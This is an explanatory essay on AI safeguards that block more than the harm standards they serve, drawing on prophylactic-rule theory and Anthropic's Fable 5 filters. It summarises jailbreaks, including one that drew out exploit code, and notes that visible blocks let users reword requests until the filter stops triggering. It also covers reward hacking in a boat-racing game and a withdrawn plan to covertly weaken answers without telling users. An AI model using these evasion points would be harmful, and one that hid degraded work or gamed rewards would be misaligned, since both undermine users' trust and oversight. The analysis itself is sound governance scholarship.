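# Who may set and revise AI deployment safeguards stricter than the harm standard they serve

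## Harm standards and the safeguards built to meet them

Companies that release AI models use deployment safeguards, which restrict what a model will do or who may use it. For example, a chatbot may explain how a vaccine works but decline to explain how to grow the virus it protects against, and a company may offer its best model for finding software flaws only to customers it has checked. Each safeguard serves a harm standard, which is the test for whether an act or outcome, such as serious help towards a weapon that could kill large numbers of people, is bad enough to prevent.

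A safeguard seldom forbids exactly what its harm standard does. Developers and governments often make the safeguard stricter because they would rather block some harmless uses than let a harmful one through. Lawyers call a rule that forbids more than its underlying standard does a prophylactic rule, and they have argued for decades about who may make one.

### "Catastrophic risk" as a harm standard

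A harm standard can be as loose as a sentence in a company policy, but legislators have to be more exact. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, contains an exact standard. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no further action as of September.

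The bill's harm standard is its definition of "catastrophic risk". To count, a risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- It is foreseeable and material, and it comes from a developer building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, which the bill defines as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- The model would contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses above $1 billion. Property can be intangible, but a fall in share prices does not count.
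- The harm would come from a single incident, by one of three routes. The model gives help that the public cannot get elsewhere with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. Or it acts without meaningful human oversight and thereby carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it escapes the control of its developer or of a user.

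The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, and harm from a model working with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

The exact number is somewhat arbitrary. The bill's text requires "more than 50" victims, which excludes an incident with exactly 50. The plain-language *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, gives the figure as "50+", which would include it, but the bill's text governs. More important for what follows, the definition covers deaths, losses and causes, and does not list questions that a model may or may not answer.

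### Why someone must write a rule about requests

Suppose a developer applied the bill's definition directly to each message, and a user asked a model to explain the main weaknesses of national strategies for responding to biological threats. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses this request to show how the same answer can help in one setting and harm in another. A teacher or a health official might ask for legitimate reasons, but so might someone planning an attack. To apply the definition, the developer would need to know who is asking, what they will do next, whether the answer adds anything to what a library holds, and how many people would be hurt. The message contains hardly any of this information, and most of it depends on events that have not happened yet.

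Biology is full of dual-use knowledge and tasks, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic's account of the filters on one of its Claude models, gives two examples. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work to isolate the parts of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A person with bad intentions can describe harmful work as ordinary research.

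Harm can also be spread across several requests. Bengio and colleagues describe someone who asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch behind a car's key cylinder, and in another which wires have to touch to start the engine. A hobbyist with an old car could ask either question, but the two answers together explain how to steal a car. Even a well-drafted rule will miss this if it covers only single requests.

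To apply a standard about outcomes, someone has to choose features that a system can check when a request arrives and write a rule based on them. These features can include the request's subject, its wording, the kind of answer it calls for, and the account it comes from.

Road law also uses a strict rule to serve a broader harm standard. The standard behind a speed limit is roughly "do not drive dangerously". Whether a driver is dangerous depends on the fog, the tyres, the driver's reflexes and whether a child is standing behind a parked van. A police officer at the roadside cannot measure most of this but can measure speed, so the road authority posts a limit of, say, 50 kilometres an hour. The limit is over-inclusive because it prohibits some safe driving, such as a careful driver doing 60 on a dry, empty road at five in the morning. It also permits some dangerous driving, such as doing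 45 past a school in thick fog, which is one reason to keep an offence of dangerous driving as well. People mostly put up with the poor fit because they can know the limit in advance and because enforcing it does not depend on each driver's opinion of their own skill.

The comparison makes AI safeguards look more reliable than they are in one respect. A decent radar gun measures speed almost perfectly, but a machine has to judge from text whether a message is "about virology", and it will sometimes get this wrong. An AI safeguard can therefore fail in two ways. The rule may not match the harm standard, and the system may misapply the rule.

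### The main kinds of safeguard

Developers can start with refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. People rate the model's answers, or write attacks designed to provoke bad ones, and the developer uses the results to train it. In the older form of this training, the model learns to either answer or refuse depending on what the user seems to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argues that this approach is brittle, especially for dual-use questions. OpenAI's replacement is based on the safety of the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. Training penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, so the model can learn to explain a subject in general terms while leaving out steps that someone could act on. OpenAI compared GPT-5, trained this way, with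 its earlier model o3 and found that GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts and substantially more helpful.

Training does not make models apply a rule consistently, though. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on matched prompts that keep the task the same but vary the apparent intent from benign to dual-use to malicious. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across the matched versions, and some changed their behaviour after a minor rewording. A developer that wants a rule applied consistently therefore has reason to add a safeguard outside the model as well.

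The safeguard is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and decides whether to block them. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers on its Fable models check every request along with everything else the model reads, so text in a file or web search result can also trigger a block.

Instead of refusing a blocked request, a system can use a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model. The user still gets an answer, and the developer keeps its most dangerous capabilities out of that conversation. Fable 5 uses a fallback for much of biology.

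Developers can also limit who uses a model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it also released the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Giving checked users looser safeguards is known as verified access. It lets developers consider who is asking, which they cannot learn from the request alone.

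Unlike the safeguards above, terms of use stop nothing by themselves. They prohibit certain uses by contract, and the developer has to watch for breaches and close accounts. At the other extreme, a developer can delay release, either by holding a model back until it has better safeguards or by releasing it to a few users first. Delay is easy to overlook as a safeguard because nobody sees a refusal, but while it lasts it blocks every harmless use along with the harmful ones. Anthropic defended its very broad biology filter by arguing that waiting for a more precise one would have kept Fable 5 from all users for weeks or months.

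Developers combine these measures because each one sometimes fails. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the first *International AI Safety Report*, compiled developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025 and found that skilled attackers given ten tries still got past the safeguards about half the time, though success rates had been falling. Prompts that get past a model's safeguards are usually called jailbreaks. Most of these measures also depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download them and train the safeguards away, and the company cannot take the release back.

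Any safeguard that sorts requests makes both false positives, which block harmless requests, and false negatives, which let harmful ones through. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" shortly after launch and the system switched to a weaker model. This was a clear false positive, and Anthropic soon fixed it. A vaccine researcher's virology question that triggers a fallback is also a false positive, even though the classifier identified the topic correctly and the rule covers it. Better engineering can fix errors like the first, but the researcher's problem will remain until somebody changes the rule or finds a way to check who the researcher is.

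Unless the classifier itself improves, a developer can reduce false negatives only by accepting more false positives. How many to accept depends on values as much as on technical considerations.

### Frontier frameworks

A developer first has to decide which models need strong safeguards. Most leading developers explain how they decide in a frontier framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. Bengio and colleagues describe the core of these documents as "if-then commitments". For instance, if testing shows that a model can meaningfully help a novice trying to make a biological weapon, the company will add specified security measures, usage controls and monitoring.

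OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework's rule that a model reaching "High" capability must, before release, have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, while a model reaching "Critical" capability must also have them during development. The paper faults the framework for defining no deployment measures for the Critical level. OpenAI lists safeguards it might use, including refusal training, usage monitoring and trust-based access, but says the list is not definitive, so it commits to a result while remaining free to choose how to achieve it.

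These thresholds describe what a model can do, so they fall between the harm standard and the rule about requests. Whoever sets the safeguards moves from an outcome (many deaths) to a capability (useful help for a novice) to a request (a question about virology), and can add caution at either step. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon, and none of the three had to show that a model would. Bengio and colleagues also found that many frameworks never explain how a capability connects to harm in the world, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell how much stricter than the harm standard the resulting safeguards are.

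### Who might write the rule

Developers write most of these rules today, including the instructions that teach a classifier which biology questions to block. The executive branch can intervene by issuing an order, as it did in the US in June 2026, when a jailbreak led the government to place export controls on Fable 5. The model returned with a new classifier (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). A regulator writes detailed rules under powers granted by statute, and the FRONTIER Act would create such a regulator inside the Commerce Department. A legislature can set the harm standard, write safeguards into law, or bar others from doing so. Courts usually act last, when someone challenges a safeguard or the power of whoever imposed it.

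Whether a safeguard stricter than its harm standard is justified depends on things like how bad the harm would be, how many harmless requests the safeguard blocks, and whether a narrower rule would work nearly as well. Who may adopt, tighten, relax or remove the safeguard is a separate question, which depends on legal authority, who holds the relevant knowledge, and who answers for mistakes. For example, a council may have the legal authority to set a speed limit that is too low for the road, and a motorist who exceeds it still owes the fine even if he is right that it is too low.

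## What makes a safeguard prophylactic

Lawyers took the word "prophylactic" from medicine, where it describes treatment that prevents disease. Defining a prophylactic rule exactly requires a standard, S, which forbids certain acts, and a rule, R.

A safeguard R is prophylactic with respect to a harm standard S if R forbids some acts that S permits, and if the rule-maker adopted R because following it would lead to fewer violations of S than judging each case directly by S.

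Suppose a model receives 10,000 biology questions in a day, and answering 10 of them would seriously help someone build a weapon. A reviewer who judges each question on its merits blocks 7 of the 10, along with 100 harmless questions. A rule against answering anything about virology blocks 9 of the 10, along with 591 harmless questions. The rule counts as prophylactic because it cuts violations from three to one. The definition does not settle whether that reduction justifies blocking so many more harmless questions. A prophylactic rule also does not have to catch everything the standard forbids, and this one misses a harmful question that is not about virology.

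The comparison depends on how accurate the reviewer is. A reviewer who never made mistakes would stop all ten harmful questions and no others, so the rule would be unnecessary. Any case for a prophylactic rule therefore includes a claim about someone's errors, and other people can check that claim.

The maker of a prophylactic rule must also have decided that catching some harmless acts was worthwhile. A rule that catches them only because its drafter chose words badly is over-inclusive but not prophylactic. American lawyers have debated deliberately over-inclusive rules mainly in connection with the Miranda warnings that police give to suspects. The constitutional scholar David Strauss defended the warnings as an ordinary kind of legal rule.

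The standard behind a prophylactic rule can be absolute. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer imagines someone who believes that torture is always wrong unless the victim is a torturer. This person might support a ban on all torture to get the best compliance with the narrower ban they believe in. They would forbid some acts they consider permissible, without weighing the harms and benefits of torture itself.

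### Why the rule has to bind when it seems pointless

Schauer treats a rule as an entrenched generalisation. For example, a legislature that wants only responsible people to drive may rely on a generalisation about age and set the driving age at 16. The generalisation is over-inclusive because it keeps a sensible 15-year-old off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets a reckless 40-year-old drive. Even a rule that fits its reason perfectly when drafted can later fit badly in a case that nobody imagined.

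Officials can treat a generalisation like this as transparent, which means they look through it to the reason behind it and follow it only when the two agree. The generalisation is then only a rule of thumb. If a police officer let off everyone who was speeding safely, the officer would be judging in each case whether the driver was dangerous, and would be using the speed limit only as a hint. But the road authority posted a limit partly to avoid relying on the officer's judgment. Schauer therefore holds that a rule exists only to the extent that people treat it as a reason to act even where it does not serve its purpose.

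The philosopher Gerald Postema objected that a strong presumption in favour of a rule amounts to what a thoughtful official could do anyway, which is to decide each case on its merits and count the value of having rules among them. Schauer, in *The Rules of Jurisprudence*, replied that people tend to undervalue rules when they decide case by case, especially rules that exist because somebody distrusts their judgment. Breaking a rule in secret, for instance, seems to do the rule no damage. Someone who knows that she underestimates how one breach leads to another may decide in advance to give the rule a fixed weight, even in cases where the reasons for it seem to be missing. An institution can also impose that weight on its officials. The weight need not be infinite. Schauer would still say that officials are following rules if they may depart from them only to avoid a moral horror.

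This matters for AI safeguards because users can argue with a model. Someone passing off weapons work as ordinary research may well have a better explanation than an honest student who hasn't prepared one. A filter that makes an exception whenever a request seems harmless will therefore let through people it was meant to stop. Verified access is less vulnerable because the exemption depends on a check outside the conversation.

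Schauer observes that some departures from a rule look more presumptuous than others. A waiter who admits a well-behaved guide dog despite a restaurant's "no dogs" rule seems to claim less authority than one who uses the rule to turn away a bear. But Schauer warns that this impression depends on which mistakes by officials one fears more. A developer worried about mass-casualty weapons may fear mistaken exceptions to a filter more than mistaken extensions of it, and so want tighter control over who can relax the filter than over who can widen it.

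### What the law requires and how officials test for it

Courts also have to turn broad requirements into something they can apply. Mitchell Berman's article *Constitutional Decision Rules* separates operative propositions, which state what the US Constitution requires, from decision rules, which courts use to decide whether someone has met those requirements. For example, the Constitution requires states to give everyone equal protection of the laws. When a business challenges an ordinary economic regulation under that clause, the court asks only whether the legislature could have had a rational reason for it, so some unfair laws will be upheld. This decision rule is laxer than the requirement it serves, whereas a prophylactic rule is stricter.

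Berman argues that many doctrines that look like interpretations of the Constitution are decision rules, and that courts would revise them more sensibly if they recognised this. He tentatively suggests that courts might give more weight to precedent on what the Constitution requires than to precedent on how to test for compliance.

A classifier threshold is a decision rule in this sense. A classifier typically gives each request a score, such as an estimated probability that it belongs to a forbidden category, and the threshold is the score at which the system blocks the request. If a developer lowers the threshold from 50% to 5%, the system will block many more requests, even though the developer's standard for what is harmful hasn't changed.

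Anthropic trains its biology classifier on a "constitution", a collection of rules about which content to block and which to allow. Measured against the harm standard, the constitution is another test for violations, like the numerical threshold but written in words. It is not the operative proposition, although it reads like a statement of what is forbidden. A question about toxicology, for example, does not in itself give anyone serious help with a weapon, even if the rules block it.

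Someone could therefore have the power to move the threshold or rewrite the constitution without the power to change the harm standard. A legislature might define catastrophic harm and let engineers who can see the error rates set the threshold. A regulator that ordered a stricter threshold would not be redefining catastrophic harm.

People lose track of the difference between a safeguard and the standard it serves. *Constitutional Calcification*, a later article in the same law review, describes how a court's test can harden until people mistake it for the constitutional requirement. Similarly, an employee who joins a company after it launches a broad biology filter may assume that the company considers virology itself dangerous, and may defend the filter long after the original reason for it no longer applies.

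### Restrictions that resemble prophylactic rules

People often justify strict AI safeguards with the precautionary principle. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) describe it as the principle that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. They argue that the principle obliges states under international law to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction, even though most experts who warn of extinction do not claim it is likely. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content.

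The precautionary principle addresses doubt about whether a danger exists or how large it is. A government could act on that doubt with a rule that fitted its harm standard exactly. A prophylactic rule such as a speed limit doesn't require such doubt. Everyone knows that fast cars kill people, and the uncertainty is about whether a particular driver will cause harm. AI developers have used both kinds of reasoning. They strengthened safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, because they could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. Extending a filter to questions that are probably harmless is a further, prophylactic step.

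Tightening the harm standard differs from adding a prophylactic safeguard, although a user might not notice, since either change means more refusals. If Congress lowered the threshold in the FRONTIER Act from more than 50 people killed or seriously injured to more than 10, more incidents would count as catastrophes, but Congress would not be conceding that the added incidents were harmless. A prophylactic rule-maker does concede that some of what it blocks is harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests "that we know are likely benign". A more accurate classifier would weaken the case for blocking those requests, but it would not make an attack with 11 victims more acceptable.

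Some restrictions serve a different value. A company that forbids its chatbot to discuss a rival's products might accidentally prevent a tiny amount of help with weapons, but that is not why it has the rule. A restriction that has a serious stated purpose but also benefits the company commercially is harder to judge. Outsiders can check whether the company tightens the restriction as the stated risk grows, and whether the customers it exempts really pose less of that risk.

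Institutions also keep absolute prohibitions for predictability. A court may refuse papers that arrive a minute after a deadline, even though the delay harms nobody and a clerk could tell which late papers mattered. The deadline lets everyone know when the matter is closed. Schauer distinguishes this reason for rules from distrust of the person who would otherwise decide. If a perfectly accurate judge were available, a prophylactic rule would lose its purpose, but people would still want a deadline to plan around. Many rules, including speed limits, serve both purposes, so better judgment removes only part of the case for them.

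### Four safeguards measured against the definition

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, although the harm standard covered only serious help towards a biological weapon. The company acknowledged in its launch announcement that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. It said it went further because well-resourced groups might seek help with highly risky research and because newer models could do more real scientific work. These reasons concern how much harmful help a narrow filter might let through, not what counts as harm. The evidence in the announcement is about the model's abilities, such as predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It does not include a count of harmful requests that the older filter missed, so the claim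 that a broad filter prevents more violations was reasonably inferred, not measured.

The filter was stricter than its harm standard in two ways. It blocked requests that were probably benign, which Anthropic calls the "safety margin." It also blocked dual-use questions, which Anthropic does not count as part of the margin, even though a vaccine researcher's dual-use question does no harm. When Anthropic narrowed the filter in August 2026, it let through many more of the probably benign requests but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and molecular design.

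In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell out over a contract term against fully autonomous weapons. Whether that term is prophylactic depends on the reason for it. If the standard is that weapons must not kill people unlawfully or by mistake, a complete ban on full autonomy is stricter than the standard, because an autonomous system that shoots down missiles over an empty sea might never hit anyone it should not. The ban would then be prophylactic, and evidence that the systems had become reliable would be a reason to relax it. If the standard is instead that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is, the term would match the standard exactly for lethal decisions, and evidence about reliability would be irrelevant. Two parties could agree to the same term for these different reasons and discover their disagreement only when one of them asked to change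 it.

**The limit on requests about building AI models** is the hardest of the four to classify. Fable models divert a narrow set of frontier AI development tasks, such as designing specialised chips, to a weaker model. As the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, Anthropic's justification drew on recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will help build more capable successors, which will do the same. The harm standard might therefore be that nobody should speed up AI development beyond human ability to control it. No single request about chip design violates that standard, because the feared harm comes from a great many contributions added together. A perfect reviewer who read these requests one at a time might therefore find nothing to stop, whereas in biology such a reviewer could pick out the harmful questions.

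The limit fits the definition better if the standard is about contributions, for example that a developer should not substantially help reckless competitors. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic argued that enforcing the limit through safeguards avoids speeding up the actors most willing to break its terms. By that standard the limit is over-inclusive, since it also stops careful developers. Critics suspect a different purpose. Futurism quotes Will Brown, research lead at the AI startup Prime Intellect, who felt Anthropic was telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Brown was reporting an impression, and the limit's small reach (about 0.03% of traffic, by Anthropic's estimate) is compatible with either purpose. Better evidence would be whether Anthropic exempts outside developers whose precautions are as good as its own.

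Suppose a law made every developer wait 30 days between finishing a frontier model and releasing it. Suppose also that the law serves the standard that nobody should release a model whose safeguards a capable attacker can easily defeat. The wait is stricter than the standard because it also delays well-protected models. It would be prophylactic if outside testers used the month to find faults that developers would miss when judging their own readiness.

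Anthropic has made a looser promise, with no fixed period. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards so that they can test both before a broad release. If the release date depends on what the testers find, they are applying the standard to each model. The arrangement then resembles telling a police officer to "ensure safe driving", Schauer's example of an instruction that leaves the decision to the official. A waiting period might also protect people directly, by giving software companies time to repair flaws that the new model could find. An early release would then itself do harm, and the wait would be stricter than the harm standard only if it lasted longer than the repairs.

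### How a proxy drifts from its purpose

The mismatch between a prophylactic rule and its purpose is deliberate, but a mismatch can also arise unintentionally. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains this with an idea from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for scoring points, which was easier to set up. The system learned to drive in circles, collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, and never finished the course.

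AI researchers distinguish what a designer wants, what the designer writes down, and how the system then behaves. A law similarly has a purpose, a text and an effect in practice. Governance misspecification occurs when a law relies on a proxy, a term or measurement that stands in for the purpose, and the proxy fails to serve it. A proxy can be imperfect without failing, and LawAI accepts Schauer's point that a simple speed limit can be worth having despite its poor fit. A proxy fails when the fit becomes so poor that the rule no longer achieves its purpose, often because technology has changed since the rule was written.

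The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows how new technology can defeat a law by falling outside its definitions. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, and it required makers of digital copying equipment to pay royalties. The Act's definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer hard drive. MP3 players, which came later, copied music from hard drives, and a federal appeals court found that an early player fell outside the Act. The court acknowledged that its decision would "effectively eviscerate" the law.

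The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 went wrong in the opposite direction. Its drafters targeted "black boxes", physical devices that broke copy protection and had almost no legitimate use. Pirates used free software instead. Courts applied the Act to the software and even to web links that led to it, which brought the Act into conflict with freedom of speech.

Sometimes a party evades a proxy on purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, and so were never "in orbit". The two countries agreed on a better-worded ban in 1979. American courts, by contrast, narrowed the key terms of the main US computer-crime statute themselves. Read literally, the statute made it a crime to use social media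 at work against company policy, and prosecutors had brought cases of roughly this kind.

AI rules contain proxies that could fail in similar ways. The FRONTIER Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's capability, but a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model below the Act's threshold. A classifier that looks for biological subject matter could miss an attacker who learns to describe the work in other terms. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that tests of AI systems become less informative once people optimise for them, and that building a better test each time treats this general tendency as a series of separate faults. The article calls for oversight that can detect when its own instruments are losing accuracy.

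LawAI recommends relying less on proxies, reviewing rules often and writing a rule's purpose into its text. A written purpose is especially useful for a prophylactic rule, because such a rule is meant to block some harmless users. Their complaints therefore prove very little, whereas they would be a sign of a problem in a rule meant to fit its purpose closely. A prophylactic rule could thus drift far from its purpose before anyone noticed. To tell whether it has drifted or is working as intended, a reviewer needs to know which harmless requests the developer meant to block and which mistakes it expected to prevent by blocking them.

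## How a safety margin works in a deployed model

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and loosened its filters several times over the next five months, publishing explanations for most of the changes. These explanations show how one company set a safety margin and later narrowed it. They cover the harmless requests the filters block in much more detail than the harmful ones that get through.

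### How the filters sort requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a document on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. When it flags a conversation, a classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to an older model (Opus 4.8 at launch) and the user sees a notice. Developers whose software calls Fable 5 directly usually get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

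Anthropic explains the margin by placing requests on a line from harmless to harmful. Clearly benign requests, such as help with debugging, are at one end. Requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful come next. Ambiguous requests follow. These plainly concern cybersecurity but could serve either attack or defence, such as searching a program for vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers use. Plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of these flaws), are at the far end.

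Anthropic's filter blocks some requests that are probably benign, as well as those that are ambiguous or harmful. The safety margin is the range of probably benign requests it blocks, which a filter without a margin would allow. Earlier models also had a margin, but Anthropic made Fable 5's much larger, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

After the US government lifted its export controls on the model, Anthropic published a more concrete list of what the cybersecurity filter was meant to do:

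| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test it, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
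| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin catches some |

The safety margin overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use. In the two stricter categories, Anthropic prohibits techniques that help attackers far more than defenders. It accepts that defenders regularly use some of them and does not claim that every request is harmful. A professional hired to test a bank's security does much the same things as a burglar, but with the bank's permission.

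The boundary for finding vulnerabilities depends partly on other companies' models. Anthropic wanted to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find, and to allow it to find the rest. If a competitor released a better model, a request that Fable 5 had refused could become acceptable. This boundary makes sense if the harm standard is about help that people cannot get elsewhere, as it partly is in the FRONTIER Act. But it is hard to apply because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

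### Anthropic's reasons for a wide margin

Anthropic's main reason for a safety margin is that classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, a request is harmful if its correct score is 70 or more, and the scores are often wrong by ten points. A filter that blocks at 70 will miss a harmful request that scores 62. Blocking at 60 would catch it, but would also block all the harmless requests that score between 60 and 70. A less accurate classifier needs a wider margin to give the same protection.

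Anthropic also wanted to launch sooner, so it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision. In the month before release, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, said it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer harmless requests to fall back over time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Wanting to launch sooner can justify an imprecise filter only while the company is building a better one, so this reason gets weaker the longer the filter stays in place.

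Anthropic was also cautious about the model's capabilities. Its framework has a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model underlying Fable 5 fell short of this threshold, but said the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. With only six teams, this could easily be luck or a difference in talent, but such results make a company reluctant to rely on a model being just below a threshold. Anthropic also placed the model in the lower of its two cybersecurity risk tiers, but still added extra safeguards.

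### How a margin absorbs minor jailbreaks

A margin also limits the damage when somebody gets past the filter. If a park puts its fence a few metres back from a cliff, a visitor who climbs the fence is still on solid ground. Similarly, a jailbreak may get Fable 5 to answer a request that the filter is meant to block, but Anthropic may have chosen to block that request only out of caution.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets the model to do something harmless that the safeguards are meant to block. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific harmful thing, and a universal jailbreak gets it to do a whole class of harmful things. Many jailbreaks work for only one specific behaviour, so a wider margin makes it more likely that this behaviour is harmless.

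At the end of June, Anthropic assessed the failures of its own filter and described every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far as minor. These included the one that had prompted the export controls, in which Amazon researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they did not already have. It is less clear that the jailbreak stayed within the safety margin, because Anthropic's own list puts exploit development under high-risk dual use.

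A margin gives little protection against a universal jailbreak, which works on the dangerous requests themselves. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make finding them slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

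Narrowing a safety margin may add risk beyond that of the requests it newly allows. When the line for blocking requests moves closer to the dangerous ones, a small jailbreak that would once have reached only harmless material may reach harmful material.

### What users experienced at launch

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covered the filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. A session can contain many requests, so the figure does not give the share of requests that the filters blocked.

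The average is also a poor measure of the effect on biologists, nearly all of whose queries the filter blocked. If 2% of all sessions concerned biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, biologists would hardly ever get an answer from Fable 5, but those sessions would add only two percentage points to the average.

Outside testers saw the same unevenness. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These tests contain more difficult technical questions than everyday traffic, so they do not contradict Anthropic's figure, but they are more informative for someone deciding whether to use the model for laboratory work.

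### The limits that users could not see

When the biology or cybersecurity filter blocked a request in Anthropic's apps, the user saw a notice. The limits on requests about building frontier AI models were originally meant to "not be visible to the user", according to the first version of the system card, which Willison quoted. Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Instead, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective at the task. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, includes a longer quotation that lists the possible methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

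Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. That is a reason to have a limit, but it does not explain why the limit should be secret. One possible reason is that a visible block helps people evade a filter, since they can reword a request until the notice stops appearing.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that protests began within hours of the launch. Critics, including AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it will not. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, which would increase its lead.

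By the next day Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and apologised. The company kept the limits, but on 11 June it revised the system card to say that flagged requests would fall back to an Opus model, as flagged biology requests did.

The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers "to respond to new threats", but did not explain why. If a visible filter is easier to probe, Anthropic may need to block a wider range of requests to make it as hard to evade as the hidden version. Users would also notice mistakes they couldn't see before.

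That second effect is an advantage of visible limits, even though it makes the filter look worse. Under the hidden version, if the classifier had misjudged an engineer's harmless request, the engineer would have received a poor answer and might have relied on it or concluded that Fable 5 was bad at the task. The engineer would have had no reason to complain about a filter, so Anthropic would have been less likely to find the mistake. With a visible fallback, the engineer at least knows to try another tool.

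### How Anthropic narrowed the filters

Anthropic began revising the biology filter by rewriting the classifier's written rules, its "constitution". Over several weeks, it revised the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then made new training data based on the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research. The detail matters because the classifier learns from examples that follow the rules. If the rules simply required blocking biology, the examples would not teach the classifier to distinguish a question about a blood test from one about growing a virus.

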